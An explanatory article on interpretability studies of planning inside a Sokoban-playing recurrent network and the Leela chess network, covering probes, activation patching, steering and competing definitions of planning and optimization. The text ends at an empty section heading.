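# Neural networks that plan internally and still fail: the evidence from Sokoban and chess

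## The two games, the two networks and the tools used to look inside them

Some neural networks that learn a game by practice come to hold information about moves they have not yet made, although nobody programmed them to plan. Researchers have studied the internals of two such networks in some detail. One is small and plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The other is roughly eighty times larger and proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Both play well but still fail on some positions, so finding a plan inside a network does not establish how reliably the network plays.

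At the start of some Sokoban levels, the network walks its character in a small loop without touching a box, even though each step is penalized. It then pushes the boxes and solves the level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the loop gives the network computing time to keep revising its plan.

In the chess case, by contrast, the side to move can force checkmate in two moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the network's top-ranked move after each layer and found that the move that forces mate ranked first partway through. At the output, that move has a probability of 5.8 percent, and the network plays a different one.

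### Sokoban and its rewards

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull boxes or push more than one at a time. The player wins when every box stands on a target.

Boxes can't be pulled, so some pushes can't be undone. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is locked, meaning it can no longer be solved. A level can also become locked in less obvious ways, such as when a box on one target blocks the only corridor to the others. Deciding whether an arbitrary Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the level. That result concerns levels of any size, but the ones in this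 research are small. A*, a standard search algorithm, took between a few seconds and 15 minutes on one processor to find the best solution to each.

The levels come from Boxoban, a computer-generated collection that Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2018. Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge, leaving an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. Guez and colleagues sorted the levels into unfiltered, medium and hard grades by setting aside those that increasingly well-trained networks failed to solve. Those networks had the same design as the one studied here, so "hard" levels are hard for this kind of network but not necessarily for a person. The unfiltered set also contains an occasional difficult level. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 900,000 unfiltered levels and tested it on separate ones, including 50,000 medium and about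 3,400 hard levels.

In training, the network learns only from a score. Each step subtracts 0.1 points. Putting a box on a target adds 1 point, taking it off again subtracts 1, and finishing the level adds 10. The median solution in the training set is 30 steps long, so solving a four-box level in that many steps scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. A run that places no box in the 120 steps allowed at testing scores −12.

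With these rewards, a loop of four steps loses 0.4 points, while a push that locks the level forfeits the 10-point bonus for finishing. Walking in circles is therefore worthwhile if it prevents such a push. But the point for the nearest target arrives at once, while the bonus comes much later, and training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step. A bonus of 10 that lies 30 steps ahead counts as 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4. That is still four times the reward for one box, so a push that earns a point but locks the level loses more than it gains. To avoid such a push, the network has to detect that it locks the level.

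### The Sokoban network

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The version discussed here is a DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from scratch and published. It has 1.29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

A convolutional layer performs the same small calculation at every square of the board, using that square and its immediate neighbors. An LSTM is a unit with a memory that it carries from one pass to the next. Combining the two gives a layer with a separate memory for every square. The DRC(3,3) has three of these layers, and each stores 64 numbers per square, so the network stores 192 numbers per square in total.

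Before each move, the network runs through its three layers in order three times, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first between passes. Each pass is called a tick, and the three ticks together make nine layers of calculation in sequence. Every layer also receives the picture of the board on every tick. Because each layer combines information only from neighboring squares, information spreads slowly across the board. To speed this up, the designers had the network take the average and the maximum of its activations over the whole board and feed them into the next pass. After the last tick, an ordinary layer of 256 units turns the result into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate of the score still to come.

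The memory carries over from one move to the next, so a half-finished plan is still there when the next move begins. Experimenters can therefore also give the network extra time to compute, called a thinking step, by showing it the same board again and ignoring the move it chooses.

The network trained for about two billion steps using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. It had no built-in search routine or world model (a component that predicts the board after each move), so whatever it has of either must come from training. After training, it solved 99.3 percent of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6 percent of the medium ones. A network trained the same way but without memory, and with more than twice the parameters, solved 97.9 and 59.4 percent.

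### The chess network and the chess engine

Writers on chess programs use the name "Leela" for both a neural network and the engine built around it. The Leela network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. The Leela engine uses a tree search that runs the network many times before choosing a move.

The network has two main outputs. Its policy head supplies the move probabilities, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The engine uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. As Sandmann and colleagues set it out, the search starts each round from the current position and at every branch follows the move *a* with the highest value of

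Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result found below the move so far, P(a) is the policy head's probability for it, N(a) is the number of visits it has had, and c is a factor that grows slowly as visits accumulate. The search tries moves with a high P(a) early. As a move is visited repeatedly, the second term shrinks and its score depends mainly on Q(a). When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses that value to update the averages for the moves that led there. In competition the engine plays the move with the most visits.

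The engine also uses this search to generate training data by playing games against itself. Training then adjusts the policy head to match each move's share of the search visits, and the value head to match the final result of the game. If 600 of 800 visits go to one knight move, the target for that move is 75 percent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes the architecture behind the recent Leela networks, calls this distillation, meaning that a single pass of the network learns to reproduce what hundreds of passes found. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should do this, so it might learn to look ahead or just learn what good moves tend to look like.

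The Leela network is a transformer, the design that also underlies language models. A language model treats text as a series of tokens, roughly words, and the Leela network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It keeps 768 numbers for each square and updates them through 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares, followed by a step that processes each square separately. In any given position, each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, and each weight sets how much one square takes from another. The policy head scores a move by combining the final numbers of the square the piece leaves with those of the square where it lands. Because the numbers are organized by square, researchers can meaningfully examine what the network holds about a single square in a given layer, such as g6 in layer 10.

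*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the Leela network's size as 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million. The original network also receives the seven preceding positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained a variant that receives only the current board, and Cruz (2025) also used it in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, because altered positions are simpler to construct without a history. Neither version carries memory from one move to the next. The Leela network makes one pass of fixed length and cannot gain computing time by moving back and forth.

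Even so, the network is strong on its own. Jenner and colleagues measured its rating on the chess site Lichess at above 2600. Sandmann and colleagues measured between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time control, but they made the network pick its first five moves partly at random, which may explain some of the gap. The full engine is much stronger. With newer networks, it has beaten Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess engine, in the final of a 32-engine knockout tournament.

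T82, the network these researchers studied, is no longer the newest. In early 2026, Leela Chess Zero's own list, *Best Networks*, ranked it fourth, behind two versions of a wider network called BT4 and one called BT3. The project was using BT4-it332 in competitions. Enthusiasts were already sharing and testing a successor, BT5, with mixed results. In the TalkChess forum thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (2025), one contributor ran both on 120 difficult positions and reported that BT5 solved 78 and BT4 solved 93.

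### Puzzles and principal variations

Most of the chess experiments use puzzles from Lichess, positions in which one move is clearly better than all others. Each comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, the principal variation is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. White can win only with the knight move, Black must capture the knight, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third in the line, although a chess player would call the sequence a mate in two.

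The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, reasoning that shallow rules of thumb were probably enough for them. They also removed those that the main network got wrong, because there is little reason to expect a network to represent a line it misses. About 22,500 puzzles remained, heavily weighted towards sacrifices. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there, compared with 47 percent before filtering. Because the selection excludes every failure, it took a separate study by Sandmann and colleagues to examine positions where the network finds the winning move and then drops it.

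### Reading a network's activations

A network's parameters are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, change with every position. Any plan for a particular position must therefore be in the activations, which aren't labeled with what they represent.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one particular thing from a network's internal activations. For the DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues took the 192 activations belonging to a square and trained a linear probe, in effect a set of weighted sums, to predict which way a box would next move off that square (up, down, left, right or not at all). They took the correct answers from the network's later behavior. Applying the probe to all 100 squares gives a map of arrows that a person can compare with what the agent does next.

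A probe's high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The activations contain the whole board in some form, so the probe may be computing the answer from that, or reading a by-product that doesn't affect any later step. Two precautions are to keep the probe simple and to train the same probe on a network with random parameters, which can't have learned anything about the game, to see how much of the score remains. Neither precaution can show that the network uses the information. As Taufeeque and colleagues explain, that requires changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes to match.

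In their own results, a probe for which box the agent would turn to next scored 74 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. But when they edited the activations to change the probe's answer, the agent's action followed in only 5.5 percent of cases on average. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because the edit changed only one square, and the activations for the other squares may still have held the old plan.

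The logit lens is a way to interpret a network's activations without training anything new. The blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020 for language models. It feeds the activations after an intermediate layer directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. The Leela network rescales its activations after every step, so Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of the later layers to zero but kept the rescaling.

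In one puzzle that the network solves, the lens gave queen moves before the first layer, simple captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the winning knight sacrifice only at the end. The network never outputs these intermediate choices in normal use, so they could be noise that happens to look like chess. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between players that each used the choices from a different depth. The ratings rose from 351 at the input to 2268 for the complete network, with almost no drops along the way, a pattern that noise would not produce.

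### Changing a network's activations

Ablation means removing a component and measuring the effect. In the mate in two that the network fails to play, Sandmann and colleagues set to zero a single attention weight in one head, which carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. The probability of the correct move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Researchers usually report such effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because changes in small and large probabilities are then comparable. The log odds fell by 1.8, from about −2.8 to −4.6, a drop that would take a move from 50 percent to about 14 percent.

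If a component is never zero in ordinary play, some of the damage from setting it to zero comes from the unusual value itself. Activation patching avoids this by using a value from a real run of the network. Jenner and colleagues run the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change that alters the best move. They then rerun the original puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the output changes a great deal, the decision depended on information held at that square in that layer. They choose changes that affect the main network's output but barely affect the weaker network's, so that the method picks up more than crude pattern matching.

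In the knight sacrifice, the original and altered positions differ only on h6, so patching that square did the most harm in the early layers, as expected. In the middle layers, patching did the most harm on h4, where the rook will give mate two moves later. In the late layers, it did the most harm on g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

Steering changes activations in a chosen direction in order to produce a chosen behavior. Suppose a probe computes its score for "this box goes up" as the weighted sum h · p, where h stands for the activations and p for the probe's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change to h that lifts the score to a chosen level α:

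h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p).

With two activations instead of 192, take h = (1, 0.5), p = (3, 4) and α = 30. The score starts at 5 and has to rise by 25. The squared length of p is also 25, so the formula adds p once and gives h′ = (4, 4.5), which scores 30. The experiment also sets the scores for the other directions to zero. If the agent then pushes the box up when it would otherwise have pushed it left, the representation influences what the agent does. Sandmann and colleagues steer the chess network in a similar way, along directions that make things like the safety of its own king count less or more in its play.

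If the strength of the push, α, is too low, the agent carries on as before, while setting it too high makes the agent start to move at random. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried a range of values for each probe and reported the one that worked best.

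## What planning, search and robust pursuit of an outcome mean

Probes and steering can show that a network carries information about its later moves and acts on it. Researchers disagree about how much more a network has to do before it counts as planning, and the groups who studied the Sokoban and chess networks used different definitions. None of these definitions requires success, so a network could meet any of them and still lose most of its games. Reliability therefore needs a separate definition.

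### Plans, look-ahead and search

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. This is a weak requirement on its own, because anything that acts produces some sequence of actions. Their definition of a *causally represented* plan is stricter and has two conditions. First, a simple model, such as a linear probe, must be able to predict what the agent will do at a possible later board position, given that position and the network's current activations, with reasonable accuracy on average. Second, if an experimenter alters those activations, the agent's later actions must change to match what the same probe predicts from the altered activations.

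A player piano meets both conditions. The holes in its paper roll predict the notes it will play, and punching different holes changes the tune. So a causally represented plan can be a fixed script that doesn't depend on what the actions achieve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC(3,3), which they trained themselves. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. This rules out merely following a script, as a player piano does, because nothing in the piano evaluates the tune.

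Many reinforcement learning researchers would reserve the word "planning" for agents with an explicit world model. Their usual example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its game and runs Monte Carlo tree search on it. By that definition the DRC could not plan, whatever it computed internally, because its designers gave it no such model. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow, which they argue is close to older usage. In classical AI, planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal state, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

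The looser definition makes evaluation hard to detect. In a program with an explicit world model, a researcher can look up the predicted result of each candidate plan. The DRC has no such explicit predictions, so Bush and colleagues accept indirect signs, such as the network dropping a bad plan or improving it. That is reasonable, but a plan can also change without being evaluated. For example, later ticks may simply fill in the rest of an unfinished plan.

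Search is a more demanding notion than planning. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The plans may be incomplete, and the evaluation may be a rule of thumb. The tree search in the Leela engine is a clear example. A network that keeps a single plan and repairs it when it looks bad would satisfy all three of Bush's conditions without searching. This difference in definitions partly explains why Bush and colleagues see something like search in the DRC and Taufeeque and colleagues, with low confidence, do not.

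Jenner and colleagues claim only that the chess network looks ahead, meaning that it uses a representation of future moves on a line of play to choose its present move. In a post that accompanied the paper, Jenner explains that he avoids the word "search" because a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might follow one promising line, find that it ends badly, and then play a safe-looking move without examining where that move leads. The experiments used positions with one clearly best line, so they could not show whether the network compares lines. Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does, and Cruz later reported evidence that it considers several lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*.

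### Two definitions of an optimizer

Planning, look-ahead and search are processes inside a system. Whether the system achieves the outcome it pursues depends on both the system and its surroundings. Writers on AI safety have used "optimization" for both the internal process and the achievement of an outcome, and two of their definitions show the difference well.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Under this definition, behavior alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible shapes until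 one held water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but that does not make the classifier an optimizer.

Training sometimes produces a network that runs its own optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) argues that the DRC is one. A mesa-optimizer must both search and have an explicit objective, and a network could search without having one. Jenner expects any search inside the Leela network to rely heavily on chess-specific rules of thumb, and thinks the network might not represent the aim of winning anywhere. A network that searched without representing that aim would meet Taufeeque's definition of search but not Hubinger's definition of an optimizer.

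*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior, regardless of its internal workings. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces (x² − 2)². With the step size he uses, each round replaces x with

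x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

The guess starts at x = 1, moves to 1.004 on the first step, and rises slowly to 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 partway through, the next step lowers it to 2.916, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

Flint overstates the program's robustness when he writes that it recovers from any number. If someone changes the guess to −1, the program settles at −1.414. If they change it to 100, the next step overshoots to about −3,900, the following step overshoots by far more, and the program never recovers. These results still fit his wider point that every basin has a boundary, just as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley only if it starts within the surrounding ridge.

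A system is more robust in this sense the more kinds of disturbance it can absorb and the larger those disturbances can be. Flint imagines adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts up a barrier halfway down, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. The robot also adds a weakness, because flipping one bit in its program may disable it, while no change that small would stop a ball from rolling.

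The bottle cap also fails Flint's test, but for a different reason. The water just stays where it is, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

Robust pursuit of an outcome means reaching the same outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. In Sokoban the target set consists of the positions with every box on a target, and a network's basin consists of the positions from which it reaches that set. No player can solve a locked level, so locked positions lie outside every player's basin, and a push that locks the level takes the game out of the basin permanently. In chess the opponent's moves are the disturbances. Because the definition applies to a process that unfolds over time, the test has to be a whole game played by the network rather than a single pass of the Leela network, which has no course that a disturbance could change.

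This criterion is broad enough to include some very simple systems. The essay *Defining optimization* observes that most attempts at a definition cover any dynamical system with an attractor (a set of states towards which it drifts), and calls these cases "boring optimization". This breadth is not a problem here, because the aim is to measure reliability without assuming anything about its cause.

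### Four hard cases

Suppose a table listed the best move in every chess position, as existing tables do for endings with only a few pieces left. A program that looked up its moves in this table would do no searching when it played, so Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimizer. Yet it would win from every winning position against any defense, which is about as robust as chess play can be.

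The lookup table is mainly a thought experiment, because it would be far too big. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) asks when robust behavior implies a planner-like structure, with a world model, a way of generating candidate actions and a representation of what the system values. To answer this, he first has to rule out lookup tables. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time, so one way to exclude tables is to limit the length of a system's description. Another is to widen the range of environments until the table no longer has enough rows.

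The same reasoning applies to the DRC. Four identical boxes and a player can be arranged in an empty 8-by-8 room in about 38 million ways, and a lookup table would need more rows for every other layout of walls. The DRC has far fewer than 38 million parameters and solves levels it wasn't trained on, so it is not looking up its moves.

It doesn't follow that the network must be planning. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, where keeping to the left-hand wall always leads to the exit. This one-line rule works in every such maze and involves no plan. Whether a wide enough range of tasks would rule out all such tricks is an open question. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* takes a first step by proving that very simple abstract machines above a certain level of robustness must all share a structural feature, which is a much weaker result than showing that they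 plan.

A thermostat is another robust system with no plan. It compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, without evaluating alternatives. If it is set to 20 degrees, the house returns to that temperature after someone opens and closes a window. Its basin ends where the heater can no longer keep up with the heat loss.

A Sokoban program could search thoroughly but have a wrong model of the game, in which the player can pull boxes as well as push them. The program generates thousands of plans, scores each by how quickly it gets the boxes onto targets, and picks the best. It is an optimizer by Hubinger's definition and it plans by everyone else's. But whenever its best plan involves pushing a box into a corner and pulling it out later, the program makes the level unsolvable. It does well on levels where its best plan needs no pulling, because the error in its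 model only matters when a plan relies on it.

The last case is a network that contains an excellent planner but doesn't use its plans, because the final layers choose moves by reflex. A probe would read good plans from its activations. Taufeeque's causal condition and Bush's third condition both exclude it, since editing the plan would leave the moves unchanged. It is unclear whether the network meets Hubinger's definition. It contains a search under an explicit objective, but a mesa-optimizer is supposed to use its objective to select its outputs, and this network doesn't. How robustly it plays depends entirely on the reflexes in the final layers.

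So a system can reliably reach its target without planning, or plan and still fail to reach it. Whether planning and success tend to go together in trained networks is an empirical question.

### From an internal plan to a reliable outcome

Many people expect a system that plans to be hard to divert from its goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective when conditions differ from those in training, and to do so more robustly than a system running on learned habits, because it computes its behavior from that objective. They assume in a footnote that internal search is enough to produce coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

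For a game-playing network, the reasoning needs at least four premises:

1. The network forms a plan.
2. The plan tracks what its actions would bring about, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.
3. The plan is ready before the network takes a step that it cannot undo.
4. The plan determines the action.

Therefore, the network reaches the outcome robustly.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, so each needs a different kind of evidence. The claim that a network forms a plan would be weaker if a probe could predict future moves as accurately from the bare board as from the network's activations, because the probe might then be computing the moves itself. Bush and colleagues train probes on the board to make this comparison.

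Probe scores don't show whether a plan tracks its consequences. Researchers score these probes against what the agent goes on to do, so a probe can get a perfect score when the network plans moves that make the level unsolvable and then carries them out. A better test is to decode the plan, run it in a simulator and check whether it solves the level, first on ordinary levels and then on kinds that were not in the training data. A finished, stable plan that pushes a box through a wall or into a corner with no target would show that the plan does not track its consequences on that level.

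An experimenter can test whether a network failed because its plan formed too late. After the network makes a fatal push, the experimenter restarts the level and gives it thinking steps before the push. If the network then avoids the push, its original plan came too late. If it makes the same push however long it computes, delay was probably not the problem, and the plan itself may be at fault. The Leela network computes its move in a single pass, so its plan has to form early enough for the remaining layers to turn it into a move.

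If an experimenter edits every square that holds part of the plan and the action stays the same, that is evidence that the plan does not determine the action. The same is true if the network works out the right move but plays a different one. In some chess puzzles, the winning move appears in a middle layer and then drops out. Sandmann and colleagues ask whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is overridden. Only an override would mean that the plan did not determine the action. If look-ahead fails, the problem is that the network formed no plan or formed a wrong one.

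The argument needs two assumptions beyond its four premises. The first is that the plan is directed at the outcome in question, because the predictions about a plan's consequences can be perfect even when the plan is meant to achieve something other than winning. The second is that the premises hold again at every decision, including those after a disturbance, because a plan that was right at the start can fail once the opponent plays an unexpected move.

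Small failure rates also add up. If each of the four premises held on 95 percent of levels, all four would hold together on 80 to 95 percent, depending on how much the failures overlapped. The network might still solve many of the remaining levels by habit, so the success rate alone can't show how much its success depends on the plan.

### How much a plan contributes

One way to find out is to disable the plan and count what the network loses. For a set of situations S, the contribution of planning is

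C(S) = success rate on S with the plan intact − success rate on S with the plan disabled.

Suppose a hypothetical network plays 1,000 Sokoban levels. The obvious push is always safe on the 800 easy levels, but it makes the 200 tricky ones unsolvable.

| Levels | Solved with the plan intact | Solved with the plan disabled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 780 (97.5%) | 740 (92.5%) | 5 points |
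| 200 tricky | 120 (60%) | 20 (10%) | 50 points |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 760 (76%) | 14 points |

The overall figure of 14 points depends on how many tricky levels the tester happened to include, so the separate rows are more informative. Planning contributes most where the network is least reliable. On the tricky levels, planning accounts for nearly all the successes, but the network still fails 80 levels out of 200. On the easy levels, the network hardly ever fails and hardly needs its plan. Evidence that planning contributes a lot to a network's successes is therefore not evidence that the network succeeds reliably, or vice versa.

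The contribution is also a net figure, so it doesn't show whether planning made the network fail some levels. Suppose the intact network had failed 5 of the 20 tricky levels that the network solved without the plan. Then planning gained 105 levels and lost 5, but the subtraction shows only the difference of 100.

If we want to measure robustness in Flint's sense, S should include disturbed situations, such as positions where the experimenter has moved a box partway through the level. If a network's plan helps on levels without a disturbance but not after one, the network is following a fixed sequence of moves.

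It is harder to disable a plan without disabling anything else. Flint discusses an example from the researcher Daniel Filan. A person who is working to make money will stop making it if their liver fails, but it would be absurd to call the liver the part that pursues money. Removing a part shows whether the system needs it, but not what the part is for.

Many parts of a network have more than one use. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in the Leela network whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. These heads seem to help work out the consequences of future moves, but the researchers think they probably serve many simpler purposes too. A network can use information about which squares a knight attacks now in many ways. Switching off such a head could therefore make the network worse at processing the current position, and the measure would count the whole loss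 as a contribution of planning.

Jenner and colleagues block only the information that leaves the square of a particular future move, and only in the attention heads for the piece that makes that move. As controls, they block the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square. If the controls do little harm, the harm from the targeted block does not come from interfering with the network in general.

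Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) test the DRC using the fact that a plan has to last from one move to the next. They choose a group of channels (the separate numbers the network keeps for each square), erase the values carried over from earlier steps, and let the network recompute them from the current board. This preserves short-term calculations and keeps the activations closer to their values in training than holding the channels at zero would. They do the same to channels they believe hold no plan. Because the two groups differ in size, they also repeat the test on a random set of plan channels the same size as the non-plan group.

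Controls like these detect general damage, but not damage to a second function that uses the same channels as the plan. One way to check for this is to test the network in situations that need no planning. In the invented example, if the easy levels need no plan, the 5 points lost there come from damage to something other than planning, and the figure of 50 for the tricky levels is probably too high by a similar amount.

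The measure can also be too low. If the network can rebuild its plan from the board within a few ticks, or holds a second copy elsewhere, the experimenter will have disabled less than they think. C(S) also measures only how much this particular network depends on its plan. A network that never learned to plan might have developed better habits, and so could perform better than this one does with its plan disabled.

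## How the Sokoban network stores and builds its plans

Two groups each trained their own copy of the DRC(3,3) and tested whether it forms plans and acts on them. They used probes to decode the plan, then edited it to see whether the agent's behavior changed. A later study examined the weights to find out how the network builds its plan.

### Decoding the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information about every square. The agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what this particular agent goes on to do, so the researchers labeled the squares after each episode ended.

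Their smallest probe has 160 weights and reads 32 numbers, the memory that one layer keeps for one square. They trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. To avoid rewarding this, they calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and took the average. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary that one of the researchers posted online, reports that the probes in every layer scored above 0.8 for the approach direction and above 0.86 for the push direction. Probes that received only the picture of the board scored 0.2 and 0.25, respectively. A linear probe can't work out the agent's future from the board, so the network must have already done most of the computation.

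A larger probe that also read the eight neighboring squares did hardly any better, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square. The scores were similar in all three layers. When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some plans had an arrow missing or pointing the wrong way. These mistakes were more common in the agent's walking route than in the box routes, so the researchers suspected that the network plans the box routes first and fits the walking route around them.

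In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the hard levels, where taking the nearest target first often fails. They left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. Their box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, and their agent-direction probe had 72.3. The box probe also correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead, which is more steps than a typical training level takes to solve.

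### Editing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the other, three boxes stand next to their targets and the agent can push the fourth by either route. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions, for a total of 200 per type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

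The researchers then added the probe's "never" vector to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the vector for moving along the long route to the activations at that route's first square. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size.

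| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rate varied between probes, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the short route in any way may therefore account for some of the rerouting. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced it. The edit specified only the first step of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. In the examples that the researchers decoded, the new plan followed the whole route.

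These levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque and colleagues instead used ordinary hard levels, where they applied the steering formula given earlier to try to change which way the agent would push a box. The agent followed the edit in 49.3 percent of cases on average, and in 82.5 percent in what they call the best case.

The average and the best case measure the same kind of edit differently. When the agent is about to push a box one way, an edit could redirect the box in three other directions. The average counts these alternatives separately, while the best case counts a success if any one of them works without causing an obvious deadlock. The researchers added the best case because the network seemed to resist edits that would ruin the level. For example, the agent didn't push a box against a wall if it would later need to move the box away from that wall.

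That explanation is plausible, but the gap between the figures is weak evidence for it, because three attempts succeed more often than one. If each attempt had an independent 49.3 percent chance, at least one of the three would succeed in

1 − (1 − 0.493)³ ≈ 87 percent

of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 percent observed. The same sum for the agent-direction probe turns its average of 7.1 percent into 20 percent, and the reported best case is 20.7. A direct test would compare how often the agent follows edits that would lock the level and edits that wouldn't.

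As with the next-box probe, the edits changed only one square, which may be another reason many failed. In one nearly empty level, the researchers dictated the first four steps and then stopped. The agent followed all four, then switched to a shorter route. They report that this usually happened when they stopped enforcing a poor plan. The network could replace a plan imposed on it, so it was evidently not replaying a fixed script.

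### Where the plan is stored

Probes combine many activations, so they can show that a plan is present without showing how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the activations one channel at a time in *Interpreting learned search*, later retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each channel holds one number per square of the board, forming a 10-by-10 picture. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels for internal memory and 32 for the output it passes on. The researchers inspected all 96 output channels.

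They found that 59 of these channels carry the plan, and named them path channels. Twenty represent box moves, each in a single direction. If a box-down channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box down from that square. Ten more represent the agent's own moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action, and the researchers could not label 21.

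Sometimes the agent has to push one box right from a square and, later, push another box down from the same square. A single set of channels could store only one of these moves. The network stores both by using short-term channels, which mostly cover the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. The short-term channels hold "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". While "right" is active, it suppresses "down" in the short-term channels. After the first push, the suppression ends and "down" moves from the long-term channel to the short-term channels.

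The researchers also traced how a planned push becomes a move. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so one set of weights copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels then compute a walking route to that position. Four more channels, one for each direction, extract the planned move at the agent's current square. Another four spread that move across the whole board, where the network's final layers read it.

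The researchers confirmed most of these labels by editing the channels and counting how often, over 10,000 moves, they could get the agent to take an alternative action. This worked 98.9 and 99.7 percent of the time for the two sets of next-action channels. It worked 86.3 percent of the time for the box-movement channels, compared with 82.5 percent for the earlier probe. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this lower rate to including moves on which the agent was pushing a box, because the box channels determine its action on those moves.

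### How the network builds a route

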